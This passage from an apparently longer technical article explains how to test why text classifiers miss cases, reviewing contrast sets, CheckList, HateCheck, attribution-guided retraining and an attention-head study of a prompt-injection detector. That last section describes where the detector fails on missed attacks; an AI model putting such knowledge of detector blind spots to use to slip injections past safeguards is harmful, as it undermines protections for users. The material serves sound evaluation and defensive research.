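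Correcting the spelling therefore recovered 35 more lines than an arbitrary edit did, or 54% of the 65 misses blamed on misspelling. With so few lines, the 95% range for this share is roughly 40% to 70%. The engineer can conclude that misspelling contributed to about half of those 65 misses, or about a third of all 100, so the original count overestimated how many misses better spelling would prevent.

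Spelling may have affected the other 25 lines too. If correcting the spelling raises the logit from −6 to −1, the misspelling had a large effect, but something else also kept the line below the threshold. If the logit stays at −6, the misspelling probably didn't matter, though it could have mattered in combination with another feature. To test for this, the engineer can edit each feature separately and then both together.

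The result also doesn't prove that a spelling corrector would solve the problem. If the classifier catches 800 of 1,000 toxic lines, recovering 35% of the 200 misses would raise recall from 80% to 87%. But the engineer made perfect corrections by hand, and only in toxic lines. An automatic corrector will make mistakes and may turn a player's name into an insult. To estimate its benefit, the engineer would have to run it on all the test lines and count the new false positives and the toxic lines the classifier no longer catches.

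As a second check, the engineer can reverse the experiment by introducing the same kinds of misspelling into lines the classifier caught and counting how many it now misses, again with synonym edits for comparison. If misspelling causes misses, it should cause them here too.

Some features are hard to change without changing others. Correcting the spelling of "not a waist of time", for example, gives "not a waste of time", which the classifier in the earlier example also missed, so the misspelling can't be the whole explanation. Replacing the phrase with "well worth the time" removes both the negation and the word "waste". If the classifier then catches the review, the engineer knows that the original phrase caused the miss, but not whether it was because of the negation or the word "waste".

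Errudite, the rule-based tool by Wu and colleagues, lets an engineer make the same edit in every matching text and also see which correct predictions the edit would break. A language model can propose edits that a rule can't express. Jeffrey Heer and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of sentences to make Polyjuice, which lets users choose the type and place of the change. They report that it takes about 70% less annotation effort than writing the versions by hand.

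### Contrast sets and counterfactual edits

An edit that changes a text's correct label tests whether the classifier's output depends on the words that determine that label. Suppose a classifier wrongly classifies a favourable review as unfavourable, with a logit of −2, and an editor changes a few words to make the review unfavourable. If the logit stays at −2, the words that made the original review favourable had little or no effect on the classifier.

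*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes making such edits for a whole test set. Experts change each test example slightly, usually so that its label changes. The example and its variants form a contrast set. The experts don't look at a model's predictions while editing, so that the edits don't target one model's quirks. To make an adversarial example, someone instead searches for a change that flips a model's prediction while the correct label stays the same.

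The strictest score is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every version right, including the original. Gardner and colleagues wrote one edited version of each of 488 IMDB reviews. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test data and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and its consistency was 77.8%. On a smaller sample, people scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits hadn't simply made the task harder.

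Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets by editing test examples from ten datasets. For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, which comes to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. They recommend recording which feature each edit changes when making it, so that nobody has to sort the errors into categories afterwards. They also caution that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure reveals a weakness, but success on a few edits doesn't prove that the model would handle others.

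Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes. They trained a BiLSTM on the original reviews, on the revised ones and on both:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
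| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The BiLSTM trained on original reviews did little better than chance on the revised ones, so it must have relied heavily on features that the editors left in place. One such feature was genre, which predicted sentiment in the original data but no longer did once the revised reviews were included. BERT's accuracy fell less on the revised reviews.

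Two people often edit the same review differently. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and compared the positions they changed. On average, both workers had changed only 25.5% of the positions that either had changed, and for the longest reviews the figure was 16.2%. A successful edit therefore identifies one change that would have altered the prediction, and a different editor might have found another. For a task with three classes, Kaushik and colleagues collected a separate edit for each of the two other labels, since the words that separate a text from one class may not separate it from the other.

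Adding edited texts to the training data doesn't always help as much as it did here. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains that the benefit can be limited when several features legitimately indicate the label but the editors change only a few of them. For example, if every editor turns "good" into "bad", the network may depend on those words and make less use of subtler signs of praise.

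Gardner and colleagues thought edits that change the label were very difficult to automate, because this usually requires a model that can already do the task. Large language models have made automating them practical. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes 3,000 edited sentence pairs that Gemini 1.5 Pro produced for a three-class task, covering all six changes from one label to another. People checked a random 10% and judged their quality high. An engineer who uses generated edits to explain individual misses should check every one, because a wrong edit would count as evidence for the wrong cause.

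### CheckList

Contrast sets start from existing test examples, so they can miss problems that rarely occur in the test data. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing a model one capability at a time, such as handling negation, typos or names. It uses three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with known labels. Users can generate hundreds from a template such as "I didn't {love, like} the {food, flight}".
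- An invariance test makes an edit that shouldn't change the prediction, such as swapping one city for another.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive.

The control edits in the chat example work like an invariance test. Neither invariance nor directional tests need labelled texts, because they compare predictions before and after an edit.

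Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SST film reviews, mostly with sentences about airlines. The table shows how often the models failed:

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping two neighbouring letters shouldn't change the prediction | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| "The food is not poor" shouldn't count as negative | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" shouldn't count as negative | 84.8% | 7.2% |
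| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" should count as negative | 74.0% | 30.2% |

The two models had similar accuracies on ordinary SST data, 92.7% and 94.8%. BERT was still 91.5% accurate on the SST sentences that contained negation. Presumably few of those sentences were as hard as the cases in the third row, or other words indicated the correct label. For someone looking for favourable texts, failures in the second and third rows are false negatives.

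In a user study, 18 people with experience in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked without help and found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those with a list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. The participants rated the severity of their own findings, but another person who rated them reached nearly identical totals.

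The typo test swaps letters at a random place in a tweet, for example turning "thanks" into "thakns". Many of the words it changes have no influence on the sentiment, so the low failure rate doesn't show that misspelling is harmless. An engineer who suspects that misspelt insults cause misses has to test the classifier on misspelt insults.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) did this for hate speech. The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful texts and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators labelled every text. If they disputed a text, the researchers dropped every text made from the same template, which left 3,728.

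They fine-tuned BERT on two sets of tweets, one from Davidson and colleagues and one from Founta and colleagues. The table shows the share of hateful texts that each classifier caught:

| Hateful texts | BERT trained on Davidson data | BERT trained on Founta data |
|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion, normal spelling | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| Implicit insults | 71.4% | 61.4% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9% | 58.6% |
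| Letters missing | 59.3% | 47.9% |
| Spaces between words missing | 68.1% | 51.1% |
| Spaces added between letters | 43.9% | 37.6% |
| Digits in place of letters | 48.0% | 43.9% |

These figures suggest that misspelling can cause misses in BERT classifiers. Since the rows contain different sentences, the gaps between them don't measure the effect of spelling exactly. An engineer can estimate it more accurately by correcting the spelling in each misspelt text and comparing the classifier's results before and after. The texts average about nine words, so a single misspelt word often contains most of the evidence, and the effect may be smaller in longer comments.

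The comparison between target groups comes closer to a controlled edit. Röttger and colleagues filled the same 421 template texts with the names of seven groups, so only the group differed. The classifier trained on the Davidson data was right on 34.9% of the texts about women and on 69.1% to 73.9% for each other group. The one trained on the Founta data did worst on texts about disabled people, at 37.1%. The two classifiers have the same architecture, so their different weaknesses probably come from the training data. Some of the texts are harmless, so the errors can include false alarms as well as missed cases.

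A classifier that catches more hate can also raise more false alarms. The classifier trained on the Davidson data caught 75.5% of all hateful texts but recognised only 36.0% of the harmless ones, and it correctly labelled 12.8% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die". An engineer who fixes a group of misses should therefore also retest the classifier on their harmless counterparts.

All these scores come from models from 2020 and 2021, but researchers have since extended the design. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, has 27 tests for most of them, and adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Mandarin. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports that this collection contains 36,582 texts. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists other work based on CheckList, including test suites for machine translation and clinical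 text, and tools such as TestAug and SYNTHEVAL that use language models to reduce the manual work.

### From a suspicious word to a retrained classifier

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied false positives. They suspected that hate speech classifiers reacted to group names such as "Muslim" or "black" whatever the context. They started with attribution, then ran a test on new text, and then retrained the classifiers.

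They first trained a simple linear classifier on posts from the social network Gab and picked 25 group names from its most heavily weighted words. They then scored words in a fine-tuned BERT with a method called sampling and occlusion:

$$
\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\big]
$$

Here $s$ is the "hate" logit minus the "non-hate" logit, and $x \setminus p$ is the text with the word or phrase $p$ masked. A language model repeatedly replaces the neighbouring words $x_\delta$, and the score is the average effect of masking $p$ across these versions, which estimates what $p$ contributes regardless of its immediate context. Several group names were among the 20 words with the highest average scores.

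To check whether this mattered for predictions, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing the group names and assumed that none was hate speech. BERT flagged 22% of them. Removing the group names from the training and test texts cut these false alarms by more than half. It also lowered recall on Gab from 66.8% to 60.1%, so the names had also helped the classifier find real hate speech.

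Instead of deleting the names, they then retrained BERT with a penalty on their scores:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2
$$

$\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary training loss, $S$ is the set of group names, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler version masks the word without resampling its neighbours. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated the experiments, largely with the original code. The table compares the results for the Gab classifiers, with $\alpha$ = 0.1 for both penalties:

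| Training | Recall on Gab, original | News accuracy, original | Recall on Gab, repeat | News accuracy, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 77.8% | 57.7% | 70.5% |
| Group names removed | 60.1% | 89.8% | 56.0% | 84.4% |
| Penalty, simple masking | 69.7% | 89.4% | 60.3% | 90.2% |
| Penalty, sampling and occlusion | 69.0% | 83.2% | 66.2% | 74.6% |

In both studies, the penalty reduced false alarms on news without lowering recall. The simpler version also lowered precision on Gab, from 69.9% to 60.6% in the original study. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, Kennedy and colleagues found that a stronger version of the sampling and occlusion penalty raised news accuracy from 92.3% to 95.4%. In the repeat study, news accuracy fell slightly, from 91.9% to 90.9%.

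The news articles are the most important evidence here. The fall in the group names' scores after retraining is weaker evidence, because the penalty directly forced them down. Kennedy and colleagues also take the higher ranks of words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" as a sign that the new classifier uses context better. But "alive", "stayed" and "ought" also rose into the top 20, and they don't obviously indicate hate.

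An engineer could use the same steps for false negatives if a word such as "love" wrongly pushes toxic comments below the threshold. The engineer would then measure recall on a test set of toxic comments containing that word. But the penalty can only weaken a word's influence. If the classifier misses "wombats" because it has never learned the insult, it needs training examples that contain the word.

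### RoBERTa on Civil Comments

More recently, Dhara and Sheth (2026) applied attribution methods to a classifier's errors but did not test the causes they suggested. Their paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, is unrelated to CheckList despite its title. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from news websites in the Civil Comments dataset. The classifier was right on 94% of 4,000 test comments, but labelling every comment "non-toxic" would have been right on 92%. It missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments, or 38%.

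A toxic comment was about twelve times as likely to get the wrong label as a non-toxic one. Dhara and Sheth infer from the almost equal numbers of false positives (118) and false negatives (120) that the classifier doesn't favour either kind of error, but the 118 false positives are only 3% of the 3,684 non-toxic comments.

They then examined individual predictions with Shapley values and integrated gradients. Shapley values tended to concentrate on a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread the score over more of the text. For the missed cases, they described the integrated gradients as weak and diffuse, and concluded that the classifier didn't sufficiently capture subtle or implicit toxicity.

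The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The paper gives Shapley values for a toxic comment that the classifier caught and for a false alarm, and integrated gradients for a correctly classified non-toxic comment. It gives no scores for a missed comment and doesn't report how many of the missed comments were implicit. Dhara and Sheth acknowledge that they judged the explanations by reading them and did not measure their faithfulness.

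Weak scores also result partly from the miss itself. If the baseline's output is already on the non-toxic side, the output for a missed comment may differ little from it, so integrated gradients has only a small total to divide among the words. The pattern would be stronger evidence if correctly classified non-toxic comments did not show it. In the printed example of such a comment, the scores also look rather diffuse, with "away", "war" and "to" among the highest-scoring words.

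An edit test could show whether the classifier missed comments because their insults were implicit. The labels need checking first. A comment counted as toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5, so raters may have been almost evenly divided on some of the 120 misses. The engineer would then have people sort the misses, rewrite the implicit insults as explicit ones, and make neutral edits of the same length as controls. If the classifier caught most of the explicit versions and few of the controls, implicitness would be a well-supported cause of those misses.

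### Attention heads in a prompt-injection detector

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (September 2026) looked inside a public classifier for the causes of its errors. The classifier detects prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model ignore its instructions. It uses DeBERTa, a relative of BERT with twelve layers of attention heads. The test set had about 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks.

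For each prompt, they gave head $h$ in layer $k$ an influence score:

$$
S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\, C_{k,h}\, \alpha_k
$$

$\Delta_{k,h}$ measures how far the head's output points toward "injection" (positive) or "benign" (negative) in the final layer's terms. $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share of the total contribution from all attention layers. A head scores high only if all three factors are large.

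Bouger and colleagues then compared four groups of prompts: attacks the classifier caught, attacks it missed, benign prompts it recognised, and false alarms. In all four groups, the signals for the two classes grew gradually through most of the network, but in missed attacks the benign signal rose sharply in the last layers. Head 6 of layer 11, the final layer, stood out among the missed attacks in both directions. It averaged 0.07 where it favoured "injection" and −0.06 where it favoured "benign".

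A rise in the benign signal is expected, because the model's final output for a missed attack is benign. The timing of the rise is more informative, since it suggests looking at the last layers first. But the score compares every layer's output with the final layer's direction, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that earlier layers may represent the classes differently. The signal may therefore appear late only because the score can't detect it in earlier layers.

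To test whether the heads matter, they switched off the six heads with the highest influence on caught attacks, and separately the six for recognised benign prompts. They repeated this with heads chosen by $\Delta$ alone and by $C$ alone. F1 was about 0.91 with all heads active:

| Heads chosen from | Chosen by | Fall in F1 | Detected attacks lost | Correct benign verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
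| Caught attacks | Full score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Caught attacks | $\Delta$ alone | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Caught attacks | $C$ alone | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Recognised benign prompts | Full score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Recognised benign prompts | $\Delta$ alone | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
| Recognised benign prompts | $C$ alone | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

Removing six heads lowered F1 by only 0.007 to 0.015, which Bouger and colleagues attribute to redundancy in the network. They didn't remove six random heads for comparison, so removing any six might lower F1 by about as much. The heads chosen for benign prompts also didn't behave as expected, because without them the classifier lost 138 detected attacks but only 9 correct benign verdicts.

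None of these trials targeted the misses. To find out whether head 6 of layer 11 causes them, the engineer would replace the head's output with its average, count how many missed attacks the classifier now catches, and repeat this with randomly chosen heads from the last two layers. The engineer would also need to count new false alarms, because a change that pushes every prompt toward "injection" would catch missed attacks too.

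Some of the misses may not be errors. Four language models supplied the labels, and the paper's examples of attacks include "How do I plan and execute a stadium explosion?". This request is dangerous, but it doesn't try to override a model's instructions, so a detector trained on a narrower definition of an attack could reasonably classify it as benign.

### What to report

Another engineer can check a claim about why a classifier missed certain cases if the report includes the following:

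- the version of the classifier, the threshold, and how the researchers found and sampled the misses
- the class or difference between classes that each attribution explains, with the method's settings and the unscaled scores
- every suspected cause the researchers tested, including those that failed, and whether they chose it before or after seeing the results
- the rule for the edits and for the controls, with the full list of original and edited texts where privacy allows
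- the number of people who confirmed the labels after editing, and how often they agreed
- the number of misses that the edits and the controls each recovered, how many texts recovered under both, and the change in the logit for each text
- the effect of the same edit on caught positives and true negatives
- for tests inside the network, the results of removing the same number of randomly chosen parts
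- for a retrained classifier, the results of several training runs on texts that played no part in finding the cause.
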